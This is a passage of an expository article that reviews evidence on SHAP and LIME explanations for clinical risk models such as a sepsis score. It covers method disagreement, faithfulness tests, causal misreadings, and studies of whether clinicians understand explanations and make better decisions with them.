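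An analyst can also keep the model and the patient fixed and change only the explanation method. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most considered methods to disagree if they chose different top features, put them in a different order, or gave a feature opposite directions. In a follow-up survey of 24 data scientists, 86% of the responses described either using an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or not knowing how to resolve the conflict.

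The interviewees worked in technology and finance, but newer studies have compared SHAP and LIME on clinical data, with widely varying results. In *Heart failure risk prediction based on machine learning and interpretability analysis*, both methods gave the same top three features: the heart's pumping strength, diabetes and age. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), several versions of SHAP gave the same top ten features for a heart diagnosis dataset, while LIME ranked the leading features differently. The diabetes study described earlier found almost no relationship between the two methods' rankings.

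*Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* suggests that the type of model is part of the reason. SHAP and LIME shared between one and four of their top five features, depending on the model and the stage of disease. The average was 4.0 for a random forest and 2.5 for logistic regression. Logistic regression was the simplest model in the comparison, so model complexity probably doesn't explain the disagreement. More likely, the two methods were measuring different things.

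Agreement between explanation methods does not show that a ranking is correct. The heart failure study concludes that its top three features are "indisputably the core predictors", whatever the explanation method. But both methods explained the same model, so they would also agree if it had learned something false. The methods can also share a weakness, such as testing the model on unrealistic patients.

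Some studies report very stable rankings. In *Machine learning prediction of oxygen therapy in pediatric Mycoplasma pneumoniae pneumonia*, each of the five leading features stayed in the top five in at least 98 of 100 resamples of 165 children. However, the listed steps include resampling the children but don't mention refitting the model. If the model stayed the same, the result would mean that the ranking does not depend on a few unusual children, which is useful to know but much easier to achieve than stability under retraining.

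### How to test whether the bars are right

The decision summary's section on SHAP values describes only the noise test. Researchers have several ways to test correctness, and each would catch different mistakes.

The most direct check is to explain a model whose correct SHAP values are already known. Prenosis could run its display software on the two-feature example from earlier, where the correct values are 30 and 20, and see whether the labels are swapped. It could also recalculate the bars for some real patients with many thousands of random rounds instead of 100. Comparing the results would show whether the display calculates SHAP values accurately for the actual forest. It would not show that interventional SHAP is the right version to calculate, because the observational version would have different correct values.

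Krishna and colleagues point out that outsiders rarely know the true importance of each feature in a real black box, so many researchers create artificial data instead. They then know which signals they used to generate the data, but the trained model may not rely on all of them. In a simulation in *RoSHAP* (2026), a single run of SHAP placed only four of the ten real signals among its top 12 features and gave little or no importance to the strongest one. If the trained model ignored that signal, perhaps because another feature could stand in for it, SHAP was right to give it no importance.

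The deletion test, which masks a patient's top-ranked features and measures how much the prediction changes, can be used on real models. Over many patients, a display that had swapped procalcitonin and platelets would do worse on it than a correct one. But some of the altered records may be medically impossible, and a large change in the prediction could then occur because the model predicts poorly on such records, not because the masked features are important.

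To avoid impossible patients, some researchers delete the feature from the whole dataset and retrain the model, a method called Remove and Retrain. If accuracy falls sharply, the feature carried information that the others could not replace. If removing procalcitonin barely lowers accuracy, the original model may still have relied on it heavily, and the new model may be using CRP instead. Retraining therefore tests whether a marker is replaceable, which helps a hospital decide whether to pay for an extra blood test, but it does not directly test an explanation of the original model.

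The last approach is the sanity check, which alters the model itself. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image-recognition networks with random numbers and tested methods that highlight the important parts of a picture. Some of the highlighted pictures hardly changed, so they could not have reflected what the networks had learned. A random forest has no such weights, but a developer can get a similar effect by shuffling the sepsis diagnoses among the training patients and building a new forest. A change in the bars would prove only that they depend on the model in some way. SHAP would almost certainly pass, because it is calculated from the model's outputs, and so would the display with the swapped labels.

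## When does a biomarker ranking mislead about the patient?

If a display passed all of these tests, its bars would describe the model correctly, but a physician who used them to think about a patient could still draw wrong conclusions about that patient.

### Causes, effects and treatment targets

Procalcitonin comes first in the ImmunoScore's global ranking, but it rises because of the infection and the body's response to it, and does not cause sepsis. Sepsis also lowers platelets and blood pressure and raises bilirubin and creatinine, so many of the highest-ranked features are effects of the illness. They are no worse at detecting it for that reason, because detection requires only a reliable association between the feature and the illness, whichever causes the other.

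Researchers often warn against reading important features as causes. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, which is about predicting live births after fertility treatment, cautions that a high SHAP value for embryo quality is not evidence that changing embryo quality would change the chance of a birth. According to *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction*, people often make this mistake anyway, and authors sometimes describe important features as causes without noticing.

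The mistake matters most when someone is choosing a treatment. The sample ImmunoScore screen lists a temperature of 39.9°C and a systolic blood pressure of 77 among the findings that raised the score. If a nurse gave paracetamol and the temperature fell to 37.5°C, a new score would probably be lower, but the infection would be just as severe. Raising the blood pressure would probably lower the score too, and would help the patient, because organs fail when too little blood reaches them. The display shows both findings as red bars, so it adds nothing to what physicians know from physiology and clinical trials about which one to treat.

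*An AI-driven model for risk stratification and prototype intervention mapping* describes a model that predicts mild cognitive impairment, with walking speed among its important features. The paper warns that its SHAP values do not show whether making people walk faster would change the outcome, because the study was observational. Yet it also links modifiable features in the ranking, including walking speed, to existing treatment recommendations, which comes close to the mistake it warns against. Those recommendations may be good, but they need evidence other than the SHAP values.

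Some researchers are trying to include causal relationships in the calculation. *Causal SHAP* (2025) uses one algorithm to infer which features influence which others and a second to estimate how strongly, then uses both results when dividing the prediction among the features. This could help when the data include the important causes. It would not have solved the asthma problem, because an algorithm cannot infer the effect of a treatment that nobody recorded.

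### Low ranks for important signs

Lactate ranks 16th of 22 in the ImmunoScore's ranking, heart rate 20th and white blood cell count last. Doctors use lactate to recognise septic shock, and until 2016 the standard criteria for sepsis included a fast heart rate and an abnormal white cell count. A hospital that read the ranking as a list of clinical priorities might stop ordering lactate, particularly since the software can run without it.

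A biomarker can rank low because it overlaps with another. Features that carry the same information, such as CRP and procalcitonin in the earlier example, can divide the importance between them. Neutrophils usually make up most of a patient's white cells, so once a tree has split on the neutrophil count, the total white cell count adds little information. *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline*, a study of coronary artery calcium, gives a similar warning about predictors that are "clinically or mathematically correlated".

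The values in the decision summary, as Innolitics reproduces it, allow a rough check of how much this matters.

| Group | Members and their places in the ranking | Combined SHAP total |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | Systolic (4th), diastolic (7th) | 38.0 |
| Inflammation proteins | Procalcitonin (1st), CRP (14th) | 33.2 |
| Kidney function | Blood urea nitrogen (5th), creatinine (10th) | 30.7 |
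| White cells | Lymphocytes (18th), neutrophils (21st), total count (22nd) | 10.3 |

These totals are upper limits, because two bars that point in opposite directions for the same patient partly cancel out. Even so, procalcitonin's first place, with a total of 26.8, depends partly on how the developers divided up the inputs. If the model had one blood pressure feature instead of two, that feature might well have come first. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves more generally that a single group of correlated features is enough to make ordinary attributions fail, even for very simple functions, and recommends assigning credit to groups of features instead.

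Overlap can't fully explain the white cells' low ranking, because they would still rank no higher than 11th if they were counted as one feature. Another likely reason is that every patient in the data was already suspected of having an infection, in some cases perhaps because of a high white cell count. The count is less useful for telling patients apart if it helped to select them. Sepsis also requires organ damage, which white cells measure less directly than creatinine or platelets do.

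Lactate probably ranks low for a different reason. It is an optional input, so the software estimates it when it is missing, and those estimates probably vary less than real measurements, which would make their bars shorter. Lactate may also carry some of the same information as the carbon dioxide result, which tends to fall as lactate builds up in the blood.

None of these reasons makes lactate less important at the bedside. A physician should worry about a lactate of 6 mmol/L, several times the normal level, even if its bar is short because low blood pressure and fast breathing already account for most of the score.

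### A high white cell count that lowered the score

The FDA's sample screen flags a white cell count of 11.5 as high but lists it under "Parameters Decreasing Risk of Sepsis". Most clinicians would expect a high count to increase the risk. The decision summary does not explain the listing, which could have several causes.

The simplest explanation is that the bars compare each patient with the training patients, all of whom had a blood culture. If their white cell counts averaged 13, for example, then 11.5 would be low for that group. The same screen lists the patient's age, 56, as decreasing the risk. Being 56 does not protect anyone from sepsis, but the average age of the training patients was 64.

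Because of interactions, a slightly raised white cell count may also affect the forest's prediction differently when CRP is 217 mg/L and procalcitonin is 5.47 ng/ml, as they are on this screen.

One kind of interaction, which statisticians call *suppression*, can reverse the sign of a feature's SHAP value. *cc-Shapley* (2026) gives the example of a patient who eats breakfast before a fasting blood glucose test for diabetes. A model given both the glucose level and the amount of carbohydrate eaten will assign the carbohydrate a negative SHAP value, because a large breakfast explains the high glucose and makes diabetes a less likely explanation. The model is right to use the carbohydrate figure and the bar is correct, but a clinician would be wrong to conclude from it that eating carbohydrate prevents diabetes. *cc-Shapley* proposes a version of Shapley values that accounts for cause and effect.

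A high white cell count could have a similar effect if it suggested that an ordinary infection, without organ damage, was causing the high CRP. Nobody has shown that this happens in the ImmunoScore. The screen may not show a real patient, since the result time it lists is half an hour before the order time.

### Would a different count change the score?

A clinician cannot conclude from the green bar that an even higher white cell count would have lowered the score further. Suppose a model uses only the white cell count, treats very low and very high counts as dangerous, and has an average prediction of 25%. With a single input, the SHAP value is the patient's predicted risk minus that average.

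| White cell count | Predicted risk | SHAP value | If the count were slightly higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40% | +15 | Predicted risk falls |
| 11.5 | 20% | −5 | Predicted risk rises |
| 13 | 25% | 0 | Predicted risk rises |
| 20 | 40% | +15 | Predicted risk rises |

The first and last patients have identical bars, but a higher white cell count would move their scores in opposite directions. The third patient has no bar, although the score depends entirely on that count.

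Comparing two patients' SHAP values can also mislead. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes a 43-year-old whose SHAP value for age is −0.22 and a 53-year-old whose value is zero. A doctor might infer that the younger patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53. That is correct for an additive model, where the difference between the two values is exactly the change in the prediction. In other models, ageing ten years can also change the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, so the predicted risk could rise or fall.

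Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this into a theorem. They treat a bar like a diagnostic test. The user looks at it and decides, for example, whether raising the input would raise or lower the score. The test has a sensitivity and a specificity, each measured on the model for which it performs worst. For any method whose contributions add up to the gap between prediction and baseline, and which treats features separately when the model does, they prove that

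sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

SHAP has both properties, so in the worst case its bars are no better for this purpose than a coin toss, which achieves a total of 1.

The proof uses the baseline, which is the model's average prediction. Changing the model's predictions only for patients very unlike this one would change that average, and with it this patient's bar, but not the model's behaviour near this patient. The right changes of this kind can produce any bar alongside any local behaviour.

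The theorem assumes that some patients in the comparison group have values outside the range the user is asking about, which is nearly always true. It also assumes that the model comes from a family flexible enough to take the shapes the proof needs, which includes neural networks but not linear models. The proof does not strictly cover random forests, because they make predictions in steps, but a forest with enough steps can come very close to those shapes.

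The larger limitation is that this is a worst-case result. The bars can be useless for this question, but they may be more informative for a model trained on real patients. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a family of simple curves with one input, the sign of the SHAP value gives the wrong direction between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP was close to random guessing at showing whether to raise or lower a feature and whether the feature mattered locally. On the simpler tabular data, LIME and other local methods could do better. This is fairly strong evidence about neural networks but much weaker evidence about forests.

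The philosophers Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring reply to such pessimism in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (2026). They cite an experiment in which post-hoc explanations made people better at predicting how a model would respond to new inputs. This does not contradict the theorem, because people can learn about one model from many examples even if no single bar is a reliable guide to every possible model.

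This error has already appeared in medical research. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that concluded that entry criteria with Shapley values near zero "had no effect" on the estimated survival benefit. A Shapley value of zero is not enough evidence for that conclusion, as the third row of the table shows.

Their remedy is to change the input and run the model again. *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) also suggests letting users request outputs for different inputs. For the white cell puzzle, Prenosis could rerun the model on the sample patient with white cell counts of 8, 15 and 20 and publish the scores. It would have to change the neutrophil count as well, or it might create a patient with more neutrophils than white cells. The scores would describe only the model, so a lower score at a count of 8 would not mean that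 lowering the count helps the patient.

### Care that looks like biology

Some features record what clinicians did. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* describes a model built from 52,554 intensive care patients with *E. coli* infections, in which sedative use was among the five most influential predictors. Doctors sedate patients who are on ventilators, so this feature may largely reflect how ill the patient already was, though sedatives might also affect these patients directly. *Machine learning algorithms for predicting glycemic control and weight loss outcomes* raises the possibility that influential predictors for diabetes and obesity drugs are also signs of severe disease or complicated treatment.

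A laboratory result can raise a patient's predicted risk because a clinician chose to order the test, even when the result is normal. Suppose a model records lactate as zero when nobody measured it. Doctors mostly order lactate for patients who look ill, so the model learns to associate any value above zero with higher risk. When a patient has a normal lactate of 1.2 mmol/L, the display shows a red bar beside it. A physician may then look for a metabolic problem, although the bar reflects only a colleague's decision to order the test.

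The ImmunoScore avoids this version of the problem by estimating missing results instead of entering zeros. Bayesian Health's device, which uses medications and consult orders as inputs, is more exposed to it.

The best argument for explanations is that a developer who finds sedative use near the top of a ranking has learned something important about the model and can investigate it. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific marks on chest X-rays instead of signs of disease, and they consider such shortcuts a major reason to use explanation tools. Babic and colleagues, who oppose making explanations a condition of approval, accept that researchers can use them to generate hypotheses and improve a system.

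Rankings can also help clinicians find data errors at the bedside. The longest red bar on the ImmunoScore's sample screen belongs to a respiratory rate of 63 breaths per minute, which is extraordinarily high for an adult and could easily be a typing error. A nurse can see from the bar which measurement to check first. This use requires no assumption about causes, because the nurse only needs to know how the measurement affected the score.

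An explanation is less useful for finding a problem that nobody suspects. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge a 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues which found that post-hoc explanations may fail to reveal unknown shortcuts. A shortcut hidden inside an ordinary laboratory value is harder to question than a bar labelled "sedative use". Developers could also hide a problem deliberately. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that decided purely by race or sex but produced harmless-looking explanations. There is no sign that any company mentioned here has done this. Still, a regulator who wants to know whether a model treats groups of patients differently should compare its errors across those groups rather than rely on the bars.

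### Convincing reasons for a wrong score

SHAP divides up whatever score the model gives, without using the patient's true diagnosis, so the list beside a high score can make medical sense and inspire trust even when the score is misleading. In the ImmunoScore's validation study, 10 of the 33 patients in the very high category did not have sepsis. If the baseline is about 32, the bars for each of those ten patients added up to at least 55 points, the same total as for a patient with sepsis and the same score.

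The items on the list would usually look sensible too, because experts chose the inputs for their known link to sepsis. A patient bleeding heavily after an accident can have fast breathing, low blood pressure and raised procalcitonin. All three could appear in red, and a physician could easily combine them into a story about infection. Babic and colleagues call this a narrative fallacy, and point to the many treatments that doctors adopted and later abandoned because they didn't work.

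Babic and colleagues also argue that post-hoc explanations give "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the black box better. They describe these explanations as simpler functions fitted to the model's predictions. Their argument, like Rudin's similar one, therefore fits LIME better than SHAP. The narrative fallacy is the stronger objection because it applies even when every bar is exact.

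In 2021 Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam published a related critique, *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*. Hatherley and colleagues cite it for the point that explaining how a model reached its output does not show that anyone should accept it. The ten false alarms support this point. *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, which draws on the critique, claims more broadly that current methods cannot provide the reasons behind an individual patient's prediction. That claim seems too strong for SHAP, which can divide one patient's score exactly among the findings. It is fair if "reasons" means an account of how the findings worked together, or grounds for believing the diagnosis.

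Hatherley and colleagues reply that critics hold software to a higher standard than people. Human experts also give explanations that do not match how they reached their judgements, and these can be biased or encourage overconfidence, yet medicine relies on them. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a perfect explanation, but the comparison is less convincing at the bedside, where a physician can ask a colleague whether blood loss might explain the low blood pressure. The ImmunoScore's display cannot answer that question, and the model has no input for bleeding.

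They also argue that explanations can help clinicians justify their decisions, especially alongside information about the system's reliability, its training data and the cases it handles badly. A physician could reasonably defend giving antibiotics by pointing to a systolic pressure of 77 and a procalcitonin of 5.47, regardless of how the forest used those numbers. The display may have helped by drawing attention to them, but both results were already in the patient's record, and the lengths of their bars do not make them stronger evidence of sepsis.

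## Do clinicians read these explanations correctly?

Clinicians can like an explanation, or feel that they understand it, without being able to say correctly what it means. For example, a cardiologist might see a long red bar beside NT-proBNP, a hormone fragment that rises when the heart is under strain. A researcher could test the cardiologist's understanding by asking whether the bar shows that NT-proBNP is making the patient ill. The correct answer is no, so a yes would reveal a misreading. Asking whether the chart is clear, or preferable to another, would only measure the cardiologist's opinion of it.

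Much of the clinical research on explanations either leaves clinicians out or collects their opinions. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) cites a review of 213 heart studies, almost half of which did not evaluate their explanations. Only 11% used feedback from health professionals. In medical imaging, the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found 33 studies that explicitly measured whether clinicians could understand an explanation, and 25 of them (76%) reported a positive effect. But the usual measures were ratings of clarity, structured tasks and a general usability questionnaire, so the 76% combines clinicians' opinions with test results. One study in the review compared clinicians' comprehension with their own assessment of it and found that the two often differed.

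### Fifteen heart specialists and three explanations

Haas and colleagues interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany. All of them looked at the same patient, for whom a random forest had used seven blood measurements to estimate the risk of decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure. The interviewers briefly introduced each of three explanations:

- a SHAP bar chart
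- a table of counterfactuals, with three rows of altered blood values and the risk the model would have given for each
- an *anchor*, a rule stating which conditions lead the model to a particular prediction. In this case, two blood values were enough to put the risk between 67% and 100%.

Twelve of the 15 participants ranked SHAP first, and 14 said that it helped them understand the prediction. But seven were unclear about something basic, such as the chart's units or what a SHAP value is. A cardiologist with 25 years of experience said, "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is." At least six of those seven must have been among the 14 who said that SHAP helped them.

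Haas and colleagues report that a brief explanation cleared up the confusion. They also report that few participants asked about SHAP values in detail, and suggest that extensive technical training may not always be necessary. That is plausible, since a clinician can use a bar without knowing Shapley's formula. A resident physician quoted in *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of health professionals' views, agreed, saying, "I don't really need to know how the algorithm works." But a lack of questions is poor evidence of understanding, because a clinician who mistakes log-odds for percentage points has no reason to ask. The interviewers could count only the misunderstandings that came up in conversation, so the true number could be higher than seven.

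More worryingly, six participants initially read the counterfactual table's three rows as measurements taken over time. A clinician who made this mistake with a real patient might believe that NT-proBNP was already falling, when the lower values were hypothetical.

Some of the praise also rested on misreadings. Six participants thought the counterfactuals could guide treatment and four thought SHAP could, and Haas and colleagues recorded these as positive comments. One cardiologist said the counterfactuals showed "which therapeutic paths we should pursue", but they show only which changes would lower the model's estimate. Another cardiologist warned that the table might prompt someone to give a transfusion to raise haemoglobin, which would be the wrong step.

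Nine participants also commented positively on using the SHAP chart to judge the prediction's accuracy. But the bars can look sensible even when the prediction is a false alarm, so they cannot confirm that a score is correct.

### "That matches what I would have guessed"

Ten of the 15 said the SHAP chart agreed with their own clinical judgement. One, a cardiologist with a year of experience, had expected NT-proBNP to matter most and said, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance."

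Seeing NT-proBNP ranked first is weak evidence that the chart is faithful to the model. Suppose a faithful display would put NT-proBNP first for 90% of patients, while a faulty display ignores the model and shows every patient the same list, with NT-proBNP at the top. If a cardiologist initially considers the two displays equally likely, seeing NT-proBNP in first place lowers the probability that the display is faithful from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 1) = 47%, because the faulty display always puts NT-proBNP first.

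An explanation that conflicts with a doctor's expectation is more informative than one that matches it. Doctors caught the asthma rule in the pneumonia project because it looked wrong. Even then, someone has to find out whether the display, the model, the data or the doctor's expectation is at fault.

Participants did not always welcome explanations that agreed with what they already knew, either. The internist dismissed the anchor because it repeated what any specialist knows: "I don't need the AI to restate it." Ten participants ranked the anchor last, although one cardiologist found it clear without any explanation.

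Some researchers use agreement as validation anyway. In *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification*, nine laboratory staff looked at 18 images with SHAP-based explanations and said whether each explanation matched their own reasoning. Agreement averaged 96.9%, which shows that the staff found the explanations plausible. A better test of faithfulness would have included some plausible explanations that did not come from the model, to see whether agreement fell.

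### Small panels, high marks

In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026) asked 12 cardiologists to rate reports about individual heartbeats. A language model had written the reports from SHAP values. Eleven cardiologists agreed that the report increased their trust, ten found the explanation of an abnormal beat clear, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid.

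Khalid and colleagues call the survey formative feedback, but also say it confirms that their reports resolve the black-box problem. When 11 of 12 people agree, the 95% confidence interval runs from 62% to almost 100%. A bigger problem is that the two published examples, a premature beat and a normal one, both explain correct predictions, where extra trust does no harm. Including a convincing report about a misclassified beat would have made the survey more informative.

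Hossain, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines*, had ten physicians review three heart patients each and rate the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. SHAP's global plot averaged 4.5, counterfactuals 4.2 and LIME 3.1. The comparison is uneven because it sets a global explanation against a local one. The physicians also saw SHAP charts for individual patients, which are closest to a bedside display, but the ratings table doesn't include them.

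One physician liked the counterfactuals because "I can tell the patient what to change". In one example given to the physicians, reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease risk by 15%. The 15% is a change in the model's output, not a measured benefit of treatment.

*Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery* (Algeffari, Alhasson and Alharbi, 2026) had the smallest panel, with five clinicians from one institution. They were shown SHAP explanations from a model that estimates whether a patient's diabetes is in remission after weight-loss surgery. Their average ratings on seven questions ranged from 3.60 out of 5, for how easily they could interpret the two SHAP charts, to 4.60, for how well the important features fitted clinical experience. One endocrinologist warned that clinicians without data science training might mistake the size of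 a SHAP value for the size of a clinical effect.

Algeffari and colleagues seem to misread a chart in their own paper. They describe a patient whose predicted chance of remission was 24%, against a baseline of 38.5%, and attribute part of the difference to "persisting hyperglycemia (A1c = 5.5%)". A1c measures average blood sugar, and 5.5% is well below the 6.5% limit that the study uses to define remission. They probably described this good result as a bad one because its bar pointed downward.

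They may even have read the whole chart backwards. The baseline of 38.5% is much closer to the share of the study's patients who were not in remission (about 37%) than to the share who were (63%), so the model's output could be the chance of *not* being in remission. This is only a guess, because a poorly calibrated model could produce the same baseline.

Ratings from such small panels also depend on who is on them. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) had ten clinicians rate three types of explanation for predictions about who would need hospital treatment for Covid-19. They measured agreement between pairs of clinicians with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. No pair reached 0.4, the threshold for moderate agreement, on any of the three types. Hossain and colleagues' physicians agreed more,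 scoring 0.71 on a similar scale.

### Questions with right answers

In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), Vallon, Overman and colleagues tested whether clinicians could read SHAP bars. Six clinicians watched a ten-minute video, then answered ten questions about the task and the charts. The sample questions cover the patient's age, the model's most important feature, and the features that increased the predicted chance of survival. Anyone who answered incorrectly received a detailed explanation to review before continuing.

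This is a sensible way to train people, but the paper does not report the scores. The FDA's summary of the ImmunoScore's 30-person study doesn't give an error rate for the SHAP questions either. The sample questions are also fairly easy, since a clinician can answer them by finding the right label or the longest bar. None asks what the bars are measured against, or whether a bar shows a cause.

In a harder task, the six clinicians then compared predictions from pairs of models that Vallon and colleagues had trained to predict survival ten years after treatment for prostate cancer. The researchers constrained one model in each pair so that a worse value on any of nine features, such as cancer stage, could never increase the predicted chance of survival. The other model could learn patterns that made no medical sense. For each of 216 patients, one clinician saw the top five SHAP bars from both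 models and chose the prediction they thought was better, without knowing how the models differed.

The clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), close to the 50% expected from choosing at random. Their average confidence was about 2.6 out of 5, whichever model they chose.

Vallon and colleagues emphasise the more encouraging result that clinicians were more likely to choose the constrained model when the two sets of bars differed more. Each extra unit of difference raised the odds of that choice by about 34% (p = 0.031). Clinicians may therefore be able to recognise the more sensible model when the contrast is large enough.

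The clinicians may have read the charts correctly and still done no better than a coin toss. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem suggests that even someone who read every bar perfectly might have been unable to tell whether a later cancer stage would raise or lower a prediction, and therefore unable to tell which model broke the rules.

A cleaner test would be to have clinicians guess the model's output, as participants did in the apartment-price experiments. Clinicians could study the bars for several patients and then estimate the model's score for a new one.

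### Would another format help?

Many complaints about SHAP are about how its results are displayed, so several teams have changed the display. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a model that uses interview transcripts to identify young people at high risk of psychosis. A standard SHAP chart for such a model ranks individual words without their context. With help from clinicians, the team designed several kinds of written summary and a chart that combines the words' SHAP values into one bar per symptom, such as suspiciousness. Twenty-eight clinical experts rated how interpretable each format was.

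| Format | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Bars for single words | 2.18 |
| Transcript with coloured words | 2.50 |
| Bars for symptoms | 3.71 |
| One written summary | 4.08 |
| Several written summaries | 4.21 |
| Most influential sentences | 4.25 |
| Bars for symptoms and one written summary | 4.32 |

The experts rated all four formats that included sentences or summaries significantly higher than the word bars and the coloured transcript. Their ratings of the four did not differ significantly. But the questionnaire collected only opinions, so the higher ratings show gains in perceived understanding.

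Measured understanding might not improve as much. A summary describes what the young person said, for example about feeling guilty over past problems. A psychiatrist can follow it easily without learning how much guilt counted in the model's decision compared with other symptoms. The summaries may also be inaccurate, since a language model writes them and an automated check found contradictions in 6.76% of their statements. The symptom bars avoid that risk, but they show net values, so a symptom whose words pushed the prediction strongly in both directions can have a short bar.

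Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo (2025), in *ContextualSHAP*, also used a language model, to add text to SHAP charts for liver disease. Five laypeople and two doctors rated how well they understood the output. The laypeople's average rose from 1.55 to 3.28 out of 5, and the doctors' from 3.25 to 4.2. These are ratings too, and they could rise even if the text were wrong. During development, the language model's text sometimes mixed up the baseline with the patient's own prediction, an error that a reader who didn't know the difference would probably have missed. Dwiyanti and colleagues added definitions to the prompt to prevent it.

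Normal ranges are the simplest addition to the SHAP chart. A nurse in Haas and colleagues' study said they would make the chart complete, and they would show at a glance which results were abnormal. But SHAP does not compare the patient with healthy people, so normal ranges would expose more apparent contradictions, like the high white cell count that lowered the score on the ImmunoScore sample screen. That might teach clinicians that the bars use a different comparison, or just confuse them.

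Haas and colleagues did not test a chart with normal ranges, so the only evidence for adding the ranges is a request for them, with no ratings of a chart that includes them. A small experiment could provide stronger evidence by showing the ranges to half of a group of clinicians and asking everyone whether a green bar beside a high white cell count means that the high count protects the patient.

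## Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

Whether clinicians read a bar correctly doesn't determine whether they make the right decision, since they may read it perfectly and still follow a bad score. A fair test of explanations compares clinicians' decisions when they see the same prediction with and without an explanation, and it includes cases where the model is wrong. Otherwise, anything that makes clinicians agree with the model will look like an improvement.

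### Why average accuracy can mislead

Suppose a model gives yes-or-no advice about 100 patients and is right about 80 of them. One group of clinicians sees only the advice, and a second group also sees an explanation.

| | Advice only | Advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 64 of 80 | 76 of 80 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Correct decisions | 74 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

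The second group makes six more correct decisions but catches six fewer of the model's errors. It would have done equally well by always following the model's advice. The average acceptance rate is even less informative, because it combines acceptance of correct and incorrect advice.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, warn that a team's overall accuracy cannot distinguish these two effects, and their experiment shows why. In it, 240 people judged used-car prices with help from an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusion from each source. They followed its advice more often when the two conclusions agreed, although the AI was right 75% of the time either way. Explanations also made people follow the advice more, whether or not it was correct. This raised accuracy, as it usually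 will when the AI is right more often than its users.

Trust ratings have a similar weakness. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less on average than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

### Step-by-step reasoning for 101 radiologists

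Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, made the comparison with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups:

- 24 had no AI support
- 24 saw a diagnosis from the language model GPT-4, with little or no explanation
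- 30 saw five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification
- 23 saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

The radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2), and 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked without AI.

Spitzer and colleagues' own breakdown doesn't support their conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. The radiologists who saw the reasoning followed 30.4% of the wrong diagnoses. Those who saw the plain output followed about 28% (30.6% when the accompanying text was also wrong and 25.0% when it was correct), so the reasoning group caught slightly fewer errors, if anything. Its advantage came from correct diagnoses, which it followed 91% to 94% of the time, compared with 81% to 90% in the plain group.

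Some of the gain also came from better advice. GPT-4 was correct for 16 of the 20 patients when it reasoned step by step and for 15 when it did not. Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the advice was correct, the reasoning group still did better (P = 0.016). When they kept only the patients for whom the model was equally accurate in every format, the reasoning group scored 94.0% and the plain group 89.6%, but the difference was not significant. The percentages suggest that only about eight patients remained, so this second check could easily have missed a real benefit.

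The reasoning probably helped radiologists accept correct advice. But a written argument about a scan is quite different from a biomarker ranking, because a radiologist can compare the argument with the image, while a SHAP bar gives no medical argument to check.

Giving clinicians more information isn't necessarily safer. When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists in the third group, who saw five possible diagnoses, followed it between 63% and 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five makes it seem as if no other diagnosis is worth considering.

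*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tests a model's advice with cited sources. In the study, 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin conditions, without knowing that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The study reports better accuracy but also false reliance. Because the physicians received the answers and sources together, the results do not show whether the sources helped.

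### Models that were wrong on purpose

The largest of these experiments, reported in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), used a deliberately biased model. In the study, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

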